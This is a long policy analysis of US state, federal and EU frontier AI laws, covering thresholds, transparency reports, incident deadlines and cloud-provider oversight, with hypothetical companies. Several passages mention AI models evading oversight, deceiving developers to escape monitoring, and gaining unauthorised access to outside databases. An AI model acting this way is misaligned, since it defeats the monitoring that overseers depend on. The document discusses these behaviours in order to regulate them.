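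Few models have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the exact number is uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first in its data. It projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reported in October 2025 that outside analysts still counted only a few. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's note on the 2026 Illinois law, puts the current number at "only a handful". These counts suggest the low scenario was closer, though some developers don't disclose their training compute, and Epoch AI counts a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one.

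### Lines based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover companies instead of models. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spends more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in a calendar year, or plans to. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute (Ball, 2025), requires a safety framework from developers that have spent at least $1 billion over the previous 36 months. Neither text has a compute threshold.

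Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that many dangers come from the way a company works and not from any one model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from spies, or hire a saboteur. It might link hundreds of small models, each trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, into one powerful system. A company-based law also avoids disputes over whether a fine-tuned model is "new", because a developer could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in any of its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten companies at the American frontier in 2025, so regulators would have few to track.

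A company might try to avoid coverage by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Courts already deal with this tactic in banking and labour law. Ball's draft adds together the spending of companies under common control, which it defines as owning 25 percent of the votes. If Tarn owned that share of Harrow's votes, their spending on frontier AI would be counted together.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that this approach would miss dangerous models made cheaply by companies behind the frontier. It could miss a leading company too. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, when it was already a serious competitor to OpenAI. It would have reached the $1 billion threshold that year only if salaries and other costs had come to at least $567 million. Anthropic would pass the threshold now, because it spent nearly $10 billion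 on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The sample wording also covers only research aimed at reasoning comparable to that of typical humans, and a company's lawyers could argue about which projects have that aim.

Revenue is easier to audit than research spending, but a company can train a dangerous model before it has sold anything. California therefore uses both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, a developer above the compute threshold must publish basic information even if it has no revenue, while most of the reporting duties start at $500 million a year. Wren, with $200 million in revenue, would have to report critical safety incidents, but the fines in California and New York apply only to large developers. Wren would have counted as large under an earlier version of the California bill, which set the revenue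 threshold at $100 million. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reports that the bill's sponsors raised it to $500 million in response to opponents.

New York's law originally covered companies based on their compute spending, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), but the amended version uses California's revenue threshold. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives the same $500 million threshold for the law that Illinois's governor signed on 6 July 2026.

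| Rule | Training compute | Company's size | Period for measuring size |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25, presumed to pose systemic risk | No line | Not applicable |
| California, all frontier developers | More than 10^26 | No line | Not applicable |
| California, large developers | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Previous calendar year |
| New York, large developers | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Previous calendar year |
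| Illinois, large developers | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, frontier developers | More than 10^26 | No line | Not applicable |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Previous 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Previous 36 months |

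New York and Illinois, like California, also have a lower tier for every developer above 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to combining the two approaches. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor to check that they follow it. For very large developers, an independent verifier would also judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are adequate. But a company would have to pass both the spending and revenue thresholds to move up a tier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion of its investors' money and kept its models for internal use would not even count as large, because it would have no revenue. Congress could close this gap by making high spending sufficient on its own.

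### Lines based on what a model can do

A third kind of threshold compares a model with other models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would cover AI no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a similar definition, for models that outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. These thresholds rise as the technology improves, so lawmakers don't have to keep updating a number. They would also cover a very efficient model that used little compute.

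Politicians like the idea because it seems to target the danger itself. Transformer quotes California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asking in 2024 whether the state should "evaluate the system's actual risks" regardless of what the model cost to train. The voluntary federal system takes this approach to cyber risk, with the NSA using a benchmark to decide which models to review.

Tests for dangerous abilities work badly as the only trigger for a reporting law. Harrow could not give notice of its February training run if the duty to report depended on tests in May. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a company would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought it under the law. A relative standard would also stop covering older models as the leaders advance. Harrow's model might no longer count as frontier AI two years after release, even though it would be just as good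 at explaining how to grow a pathogen.

Capability works better as an additional trigger. If Wren had stayed below 10^26 operations but its model matched Harrow's on a government body's tests, the regulator could bring Wren under the law. Wren could not avoid coverage by testing less, although the regulator would probably learn of the model only after its release.

### How thresholds age

Over time, a fixed compute threshold covers many models that are no longer near the frontier and misses some that are as capable as those it was meant to cover. More models cross the threshold each year because companies can afford more compute. Epoch AI's median projection has more than 200 models above 10^26 operations by 2030, which would give a small agency a lot of reports to read. Developers also learn to get the same abilities from less compute. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying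 narrow* estimates that the efficiency of training methods often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, another company could match Harrow's 3 × 10^26 model with less than 10^26 operations about 25 months later, and would not have to report it. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that developers have a reason to use less compute even without a law, because it costs them money.

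Raising the threshold excludes more ordinary models but also misses more of the efficient, dangerous ones, and lowering it does the reverse. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours a threshold that rises over time, so that it affects only a few frontier systems. This makes sense if the danger always comes from the newest and largest models, but much less sense for help with biological weapons, which does not become safer when a better model appears.

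Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce official in charge could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but never lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years, and any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication. The official would also have to choose levels that cover the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient training methods. But greater efficiency is usually a reason to lower the compute threshold, which the official could not do. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to be excellent at designing pathogens, only Congress could bring models trained with that much compute under the law.

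A reasonable argument for this restriction is that it assures small companies that an official can't extend the law to them without a vote in Congress. Congress could keep most of that assurance while letting the official lower the compute threshold within a set range, say to 10^25 operations, after publishing evidence of a particular danger. The financial thresholds could stay the same, so the heavier duties would still apply only to rich companies.

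Thresholds based on the cost of compute make one of these problems worse. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that its drafters added the cost requirement so that falling prices wouldn't bring too many models under the bill. At Harrow's rental prices, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. If prices fell by a third, a training run of that size would cost less than $100 million and would no longer be covered.

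No official in California can change the thresholds in SB 53. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust its definition of a covered developer, but the legislature replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, the first of which are due by 1 January 2027. LawAI argues that quick and easy updating should be central to the design because every threshold eventually becomes obsolete. The legislature itself found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions California still faces as it puts SB 53 into effect.

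### Models made from other models

Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a large model's answers, reproducing some of the large model's abilities with far less compute. Suppose Wren did this with Harrow's model, training a 30-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of even the EU's threshold. Harrow's 3 × 10^26 operations probably would not count towards Wren's total under the American definitions, because Wren's model is new rather than a modified copy of Harrow's.

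According to the National Law Review, New York's law originally defined frontier models to expressly include those made by distillation, or training on another model's answers. The amended definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no longer mention them. Restoring the clause, with a minimum cost to exempt students and hobbyists, would close a large gap. A regulator would need to see training records to apply it, since it may be impossible to tell from a finished model whose answers it was trained on.

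A company can also start from another developer's weights. If Wren downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^24, the result is still a frontier model, because the state definitions include the original training. But California and New York count a company as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. Wren used one percent of that amount, so it would not have to report anything, even if its fine-tuning had removed the safeguards against helping with weapons. The original developer's report would cover the model with those safeguards still in place.

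SB 1047 had a separate threshold for this case, which the Assembly committee's analysis of the bill gives as 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning. Wren would have escaped that threshold too. Under Ball's draft, whoever fine-tunes a model is the developer of the result, but only companies above the spending threshold are required to have the safety framework. A rule based on the purpose of the fine-tuning would be more useful. Removing safeguards takes very little compute, so any compute threshold low enough to catch it would also cover thousands of harmless projects.

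In New York, companies that only host or use someone else's model have no duties as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A hospital that buys access to Harrow's model does not become a frontier developer, and neither does Tarn by renting out the chips.

### Foreign developers and shared training runs

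The state laws can apply to companies based anywhere. Crowell & Moring reads them as covering any developer above the threshold whose models people in California, New York or Illinois can use. A German company that trained a model in Berlin would therefore have to report if it offered the model to New Yorkers. Commerce's 2024 proposal would not have covered that company. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so if the company kept the model for its own staff in Berlin, it would have to report to New York only if some of the development had taken place in New York. The EU's law also applies wherever the developer is based.

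Dividing a training run among several data centres does not change the total number of operations. If Wren used 6 × 10^25 operations in Ohio and 5 × 10^25 in Texas on the same model, it would still pass 10^26. A cluster threshold like the one in the 2024 proposal applies to the hardware instead, and might cover neither site. Rahman warns that newer training methods need much less data to pass between sites, and recommends cluster registration alongside the thresholds for models.

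Two companies might also train one model together, each contributing less than the threshold. New York's law and a version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, both define a "person" to include a group acting in concert, so the partners would count as one developer. Neither definition specifies which partner has to file, so a regulator would be wise to hold both responsible until one files.

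## Writing the developer's report: contents, deadlines and recipients

A law that covers Harrow must also specify what the company reports, when it files and who receives the report. The state laws leave most of the content to the developer. They require a public description of its methods and a summary of its findings, but they don't specify any tests or set a standard for the summary. Under the EU's system, developers give much more detail, and it goes to a regulator. The FRONTIER Act would have developers publish more than they do under the EU's system but report less to the regulator.

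### Methods, summaries and results

In the frontier AI framework, a large developer explains how it decides which abilities would be dangerous, tests for them, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. The Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of SB 53 lists ten subjects, including the danger that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The developer must review the framework every year, and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. New York's law has the same list but requires the developer to describe each subject "in detail" (New York State Senate, 2026). Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), but its framework requirement starts a year later.

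Harrow could write a framework that satisfied all three states before training any model. A regulator reading it would learn that Harrow tests whether its models help with pathogens, and perhaps what score Harrow would find concerning, but not what the June model scored.

The developer publishes the findings in a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took under its framework. Wren, with $200 million in revenue, has to give only the basic facts, so it doesn't have to report whether it tested for dangerous abilities.

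Even Harrow would have to disclose little in its summaries. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they handle catastrophic risks. Harrow could publish two sentences on biological weapons while a rival published thirty pages. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, a requirement that the law firm Wilson Sonsini found in neither California's law nor New York's. Researchers could then collect the summaries automatically, but they still couldn't compare two companies that don't describe their tests.

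According to Cooley, New York's original law required developers to publish a safety protocol detailing their testing procedures, and it banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law has neither provision, but it lets the state's new AI office add reporting requirements by regulation, so New York could require fuller results without another vote in the legislature.

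The EU comes closest to requiring the results themselves. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) give the AI Office a Model Report covering the model, its evaluations and their results, the safeguards, and the company's reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. The public gets a summarised version at most. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's reports to regulators. Kodama and Chen quote a warning in Commission guidelines that companies that refuse to sign may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

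Under the FRONTIER Act, the public report at release would have to include information on each catastrophic risk assessment and "the results of each such assessment". This is stronger than California's wording, but the next paragraph of the U.S. House of Representatives text calls the contents "summaries", so Harrow's lawyers could argue that summaries are enough. The duty applies to every frontier developer, but it covers only assessments made under a framework. Only large developers need to have a framework, so a smaller developer like Wren could truthfully list no assessments.

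Legislators who want test scores also have to require them explicitly, because a developer can write an assessment without running any tests. Harrow's assessment might conclude that the risk from its model is low on the basis of ten tests or a meeting.

| Rule | Methods | Test results | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Public framework | Summary | Public |
| New York | Public framework, "in detail" | Summary | Public |
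| Illinois | Public framework from 2028 | Machine-readable summary | Public |
| EU Code of Practice | Framework for the AI Office | Results in a Model Report | AI Office; the public gets a summary at most |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Public framework | Results of assessments | Public, with redactions; Commerce gets everything |

The Commerce official in charge could require scores through rules on the format of these reports. The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose the results, methods, benchmarks or thresholds of tests for catastrophic risk, so New York's power to ask for more would lose most of its value.

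### One test, reported properly

Suppose Harrow wants to know whether its model could help a novice grow a pathogen. Its testers can't safely try this for real, so they use 200 unpublished questions about why a virology experiment has failed. A useful entry in the report might look like this:

| Item | Harrow's entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Final weights of 20 May, identical to the June release |
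| Effort | 120 staff hours improving prompts and adding search tools |
| Score with safeguards off, plain prompts | 38% (31–45) |
| Score with safeguards off, best prompts and tools | 62% (55–69) |
| Score with safeguards on | 3% (1–6) |
| Score with safeguards on, after an outside tester spent 40 hours trying to bypass them | 22% (16–28) |
| Human baseline | 36 virologists, each in their own specialty: 45% (39–51) |
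| Level of concern set in advance | At or above the virologists' average |
| Not tested | Hands-on laboratory work; the model after further fine-tuning |

The ranges in brackets are 95 percent intervals. For most of the model's scores, they come from the standard formula for a proportion:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For a score of 62 percent on 200 questions, the margin is 6.7 percentage points either way. With only 20 questions, it would be about 21 points, too wide to tell whether the model had really beaten the virologists. The formula works badly for scores near zero, so the 3 percent figure needs a variant of it.

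The report could instead say only "The model passed our biological weapons evaluation". That would be true if Harrow counts a low score with the safeguards on as a pass. But it leaves out that the underlying model outscores specialists, so anyone who stole the finished weights and removed the safeguards would have a very capable adviser. It also leaves out how much the outside tester achieved in a week.

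The line on testing effort matters just as much, because without the hours spent and the methods used, a regulator can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or too little testing. If Harrow's testers had used only plain prompts, they would have reported a score below the virologists' average, and the model would have stayed under the level of concern.

The model version is easy to overlook, but if Harrow had tested the weights of 5 May and then fine-tuned the model for two more weeks, its scores would describe a model that nobody was going to use. The intervals account only for chance in which questions went into the test. They don't show whether people who do well on the questions can also do the work in a laboratory, so the entry needs a line on what Harrow didn't test.

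No American law or bill yet requires these items. SB 53 only encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in their transparency reports. The EU's Code goes further on testing quality, often requiring signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless they can conclusively rule out a risk with a less advanced one. It also provides for evaluators to have adequate access to the model, which may include access to a version with minimal safeguards, as Kodama and Chen explain. Harrow couldn't fill in half of its table without such a version.

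A regulator could prescribe this form without choosing any of the tests. Filling it in would add little work, since a competent testing team already records all this information.

### Before training, at release or every three months

None of the state laws requires notice of a planned training run. From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, New York offices, contacts and principal owners, including anyone who owns at least 5 percent of a private company. Illinois has a comparable filing, and the FRONTIER Act would create a federal one, renewed yearly. Officials would learn from these filings that Harrow exists and whom to contact there, but not that it was about to start its largest training run yet.

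The EU's AI Act does require a company to notify the Commission of the model itself, within two weeks of passing 10^25 training operations or learning that it will. Harrow decided in September to do a training run thirty times that size, so its notice would be due well before training began in February.

The American deadline for reporting test results is the model's release, so Harrow has to publish its transparency report before or when it releases the model. If it releases the model on the morning of 15 June, it can comply by posting the report an hour earlier. State officials read the results at the same time as everyone else, which leaves no time to warn a hospital. The FRONTIER Act has the same deadline. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes the EU's system as focused on pre-market assessments, but developers can submit the Model Report as late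 as the day of release.

The FRONTIER Act would let officials receive the report earlier in one situation. Suppose Harrow lets power grid operators use the model in May under a confidentiality agreement made for national security reasons. Harrow could delay the public report until the open release, but it would have to send the report to Commerce before the grid operators got access or at the same time. Congress could extend early filing to every developer by requiring them to send their results to Commerce, say, 14 days before any release. The short wait would place some burden on Harrow, but it still wouldn't need anyone's permission to release the model.

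Harrow's September round of fine-tuning raises another timing problem, because a new report is due only if the company has "substantially modified" the model. In the three states, the developer's own framework explains how it decides whether a change is big enough to count. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce official to set the criteria within 180 days of enactment, and lists releasing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model and adding a new feature as examples. Having the official set the criteria is better, since a company that has just finished an expensive update has an interest in calling it minor.

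### Risks from internal use

Like California's SB 53, New York's and Illinois's laws and the FRONTIER Act require large developers to send officials confidential summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months. An earlier version of SB 53 would have included the assessments in developers' public disclosures, but amendments replaced this with the confidential summaries, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

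Three months is a long time in this industry. If Harrow files at the end of March and June, and its engineers start using the new model in early May, that use first appears in the June summary, two weeks after the public launch. A developer may propose a different schedule. In California it only has to choose a reasonable one and notify the state in writing, while New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act require the agency to agree.

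The texts may also differ on whether a developer must make an assessment at all. The states require a summary of "any assessment" of internal-use risk, so a developer that made none in a given quarter could argue it had nothing to send. The FRONTIER Act requires "a summary of an assessment" at least every three months, which is easier to read as requiring the developer to make one. None of the four texts lists what the summary must contain. For Harrow, a useful summary would include how many copies of the model are running, what they can do without human approval, which safeguards are off inside the company, and any attempts by the model to get around its limits.

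### Incidents: 24 hours to 15 days

| Rule | Usual deadline | Most urgent deadline | Does the theft of Harrow's weights count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | 24 hours | Only if it leads to death or injury |
| New York | 72 hours | 24 hours | Only if it leads to death or injury |
| Illinois | 72 hours | 24 hours | Only if it leads to death or injury |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 2 days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes, within 5 days |
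| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours | 24 hours | Yes |

The American 24-hour deadline applies when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A deadline's starting point can matter as much as its length. Suppose Harrow's engineers find logs on 10 March that probably show an intruder copying the weights, and a forensic team confirms it on 24 March. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours run from when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the report would be due on 13 March. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. If the theft had led to an injury and so counted as an incident in California, Harrow could argue that it discovered the theft only on 24 March and had until 8 April.

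Unlike the state texts, the FRONTIER Act also covers loss of control even if no one is injured. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", but the intrusions of summer 2026 would arguably qualify. All four American texts cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The bill requires developers to report the most dangerous cases to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The 72-hour duty to report to Commerce applies "except as provided" in the 24-hour rule, so a developer could conclude that it doesn't have to tell Commerce about those cases. The sponsors presumably didn't intend that, and could fix the drafting by requiring both reports.

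The first report of an incident is short everywhere in the United States. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A short report is sensible for a company in the middle of an emergency, but California doesn't require a fuller account later. Developers may amend their reports if they learn more. The EU's Code requires an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The final report must give the chain of events, the root cause, and the corrective measures the company took or recommends. Cruise's failure in 2023 to report that its car had dragged a pedestrian shows why a regulator shouldn't rely on a short first statement. New York's office could issue regulations requiring more information after an incident, and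 so could the Commerce official under the FRONTIER Act.

None of the American texts requires a developer to tell the victim, who has to hope that the regulator passes the news on.

### Who receives the reports

Developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York. Illinois requires them to send reports to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as an emerging patchwork. The duplication creates little extra work for public documents, because Harrow can post one transparency report that satisfies all three states. Each state also lets it put the required information in the longer "system card" that developers often publish with a model. Incident reports are more of a burden because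 they have separate deadlines.

California and New York let a developer meet their incident rules by following an equivalent federal rule that the state's agency has designated. New York also requires a copy of each federal report. Wilson Sonsini points out that Illinois is stricter, because the federal standard must also match its rules on risk assessments and independent audits. A common form would save more work than any of these provisions. The three states could agree on one without waiting for Congress, because their definitions of an incident are nearly identical.

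An agency's power to share a report with the federal government depends on the state. California's officials may forward incident reports, but the law doesn't expressly allow them to forward the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk. New York's office may share both. If Harrow's June summary showed that the model could break into hospital networks, New York's office could send it to the federal government the same day, but California's officials would first need to consult a lawyer.

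The FRONTIER Act would have developers send all their reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to review every incident report and quarterly summary. State attorneys general could opt in to receive copies. One expert reader is better than several offices without specialists, and keeping copies in up to fifty states would create many more places from which they could be stolen. The bill requires the Under Secretary to limit access to staff who need the information. It leaves the secure transmission of copies to regulations and sets no similar limit on access within the attorneys general's offices.

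### What a developer may withhold

A report on a dangerous ability can help people who want to use that ability. Harrow's pathogen entry leaves out the most dangerous material: the questions, the model's answers, and the prompts that defeated the safeguards. Publishing the questions would also ruin the test, because later models would learn the answers from their training text. The scores are less sensitive, but a figure of 22 percent after 40 hours of attempts still shows a would-be attacker that persistence works.

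Harrow could handle this by dividing the information. The public report would state that the model outscored virologists when its safeguards were off, and that a tester found ways around the safeguards. The regulator would get the whole table. The questions and transcripts would stay on Harrow's premises, where an inspector could read them. Trade secrets are a smaller problem, because a test score reveals little about how Harrow trained the model. The prompts and tools that raised the score from 38 to 62 percent might help a competitor, so Harrow could keep those on its premises too.

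The three states let developers redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the redacted text for five years. It doesn't have to send that text to the state, so California's officials see the same redacted version as the public unless they can get the original some other way.

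The FRONTIER Act would close this gap by requiring the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. It also adds a broad reason for redaction, the protection of "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could cover almost any description of a safeguard. The unredacted copy makes this less worrying, but it adds only facts that the developer wrote down and then blacked out. If Harrow publishes a thin report with no redactions, the Under Secretary gets the same thin report. Requirements for a report's contents therefore have to come before rules on redaction.

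Companies will also write less if they think a newspaper can obtain their confidential filings. California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws. The FRONTIER Act's express exemption from the federal Freedom of Information Act covers only material from the independent verification of very large developers, not incident reports, quarterly summaries or the unredacted copies. The general exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information would probably protect much of this, but Harrow's lawyers would have to argue the point document by document. Adding one sentence to the Act could extend the express exemption to these documents.

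### False statements in confidential reports

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The ban also covers what Harrow tells the state in a quarterly summary or an incident report, because it isn't limited to published documents. New York and Illinois use the same wording. All three laws excuse statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

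The FRONTIER Act's ban is much narrower. It applies only to the transparency report at release, and only if the developer knowingly makes an inaccurate statement or conveys a false impression. It would cover a release report sent privately to Commerce because the release was confidential, but not the quarterly summaries, incident reports or public framework. The bill has separate penalties for false information in a registration statement, and for material misrepresentations or omissions in a very large developer's response to its verifier.

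Suppose Harrow's June summary tells Commerce that employees use the new model only to suggest code, when hundreds of copies are running experiments overnight without supervision. The bill contains no specific penalty for that lie. Harrow could still be prosecuted, because knowingly making a materially false statement to a government agency is a federal crime. But prosecutors would have to prove the crime beyond a reasonable doubt, and would probably bring such cases only against the worst offenders. Commerce could also argue that a false summary doesn't satisfy the duty to send one, but a court might disagree.

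This gap is a problem because the agency depends far more on the developer's honesty in confidential reports than in public ones. Rivals, journalists and former employees can challenge a false claim in a public report, but hardly anyone outside the agency will ever see a confidential one. The simplest fix would be to extend the ban to every report and document under the act.

### The first year under SB 53

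A large developer on the standard schedule must send California's Office of Emergency Services four summaries of internal-use risk by the end of 2026, none of which the public can read. The office's first public report on incidents, with anonymised totals, is due on 1 January 2027. New York's first is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

California's first incident total could be very low or zero, even after a year of serious incidents. A November 2026 review for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer and colleagues says that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Such intrusions generally fall outside California's definition of an incident, so a low total would reflect that definition more than how the models behaved.

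There is less evidence about the quality of the frameworks. When California's legislature passed the law in 2025, it found that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail. A year later, Singer and colleagues still list the right level of detail among the choices California has to make. They also want the state to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. The group knows the subject well, but not all of them are still outsiders, since one has joined Anthropic and another has joined the California office that receives the reports.

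SB 53 may discourage detail because it makes a developer's framework binding. Suppose Harrow promises not to release a model that beats virologists unless its safeguards hold the score below 10 percent. Given the 22 percent result in May, Harrow would breach its framework by releasing the model. If it promises only to "take evaluation results into account", it can hardly ever be in breach, so a careful lawyer will recommend that wording. New York's requirement to describe methods "in detail" gives a regulator some grounds to object to such vague wording. The FRONTIER Act would address the problem more directly by having Commerce set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year.

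## Setting the duties of cloud providers

Tarn can't report Harrow's test results, because Harrow runs the tests and Tarn never sees them. But Tarn has a contract with Harrow, can measure how much computing Harrow uses, and can cut off its access. Proposals for cloud providers build on these three things.

### What a provider can fairly do

The possible duties run from the lightest to the heaviest:

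| Duty | What Tarn would do | Burden on Tarn | Intrusion on Harrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep usage records | Store bills and chip-hours for some years | Very low, since it already has them | Very low while they stay with Tarn |
| Identify the customer | Check Harrow's registration, directors and owners | Low for a few large customers | Low, since Harrow's bank already knows all this |
| Ask for proof of reporting | See a regulator's receipt before the job starts | Low | Low, though a missing receipt delays the run |
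| Notify the government | Report who is running a very large job, and when | Moderate, since it must decide which jobs count | Moderate, since officials learn Harrow's plans from Tarn |
| Withdraw service | Cut off the cluster | High, with lost rent and perhaps a lawsuit | Severe |

Withdrawing service is a much more drastic step than a cloud provider's other duties. Harrow pays about $200,000 an hour, so a two-week suspension would idle chips that rent for about $67 million over that period. Tarn shouldn't have to suspend service on its own suspicion, and a law could limit suspensions to cases where an official has issued an order that Harrow can appeal.

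Asking for a receipt achieves the most for the effort involved. Tarn wouldn't have to judge whether the run was dangerous or read anything Harrow had filed. But a regulator can issue a receipt only if developers have to file before training. The EU's early notice would meet that condition, but no state law has an equivalent, so Harrow would have nothing from California to show Tarn in February.

### Know-your-customer checks for large runs

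The most detailed scheme for identifying customers is in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). It sets a threshold for the total compute a customer uses, starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. Providers would watch for customers approaching the threshold and check them before they crossed it.

Harrow would give Tarn its registration papers, its tax number, and lists of its directors and senior managers. Tarn would also record the dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of Harrow's key staff and major owners. Harrow would describe the purpose of the job in general terms. Tarn would watch for use that didn't match the stated purpose, such as when a customer claimed to be serving a finished model but seemed to be training a new one.

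Tarn would keep most of this in its own files and report only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Egan and Heim suggest including companies that are on sanctions lists, have unclear funding, or have strong links to a country of concern. Tarn could look up much of this, so it would have to guess less than a bank does when judging whether a deposit is suspicious. Another suggested factor is a request for much more compute than today's best models need, so Harrow could match the profile even if its ownership raised no concerns.

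Hourly bills give only an upper limit on the number of operations a customer has performed, although Egan and Heim consider the total easy to work out from them. Tarn's cluster could have performed at most 7.7 × 10^26 operations between February and April, and Harrow achieved 40 percent of that. At the maximum rate, the run would have passed 10^26 operations on 12 February, but at the actual rate it passed them on 1 March. The maximum is still the better trigger for an identity check, because Tarn can calculate it from the contract before the chips start running.

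A customer could also split its order among several providers and stay below the threshold at each. Egan and Heim would like providers to share information to detect this, but they warn that antitrust law may restrict rivals from doing so. Providers could avoid this problem by sending their totals for each customer to the regulator, which would add them up.

### The provider as intermediary

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) goes further and gives the provider four roles. As a securer, Tarn protects the building, the machines and the network. As a record keeper, it stores information on customers and their use of the cluster. As a verifier, it checks some of what customers declare. As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules.

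Suppose Harrow declared that it was training six small models, none of them above the threshold. Tarn would compare that declaration with Harrow's pattern of use and flag any mismatch. Under a stricter version, Tarn would release the chips only after Harrow proved that it had notified the government. Heim and colleagues would often have Tarn keep its records and hand them over only when the law required it, or report only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. For a very large run, they think a regulator might reasonably want automatic notice.

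The paper rates record keeping and account suspension as highly feasible, because providers already do both. Identity checks are likely feasible with a rigorous enough process. But a provider can't confirm what data a customer used, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code or data. So although the paper argues for a large role for providers like Tarn, it would not have Tarn vouch for Harrow's pathogen test.

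Of cloud providers' roles, security gets the least attention in law. Heim and colleagues judge that providers' usual defences, combined with good security by the customer, probably stop opportunistic attackers but not well-funded, persistent ones. If the intruder who copied Harrow's weights in March came in through Tarn's network, Tarn might find the traces first. A duty to tell Harrow within a day would be a small burden on Tarn, and the notice would start the reporting period for Harrow's own incident report.

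The paper offers a conceptual model, not a finished policy, and the enforcement role it proposes would need new law. The federal powers it describes allowed officials to restrict foreign customers with a pattern of malicious cyber activity, but did not expressly allow anyone to order Tarn to stop a training run because the model might later prove dangerous.

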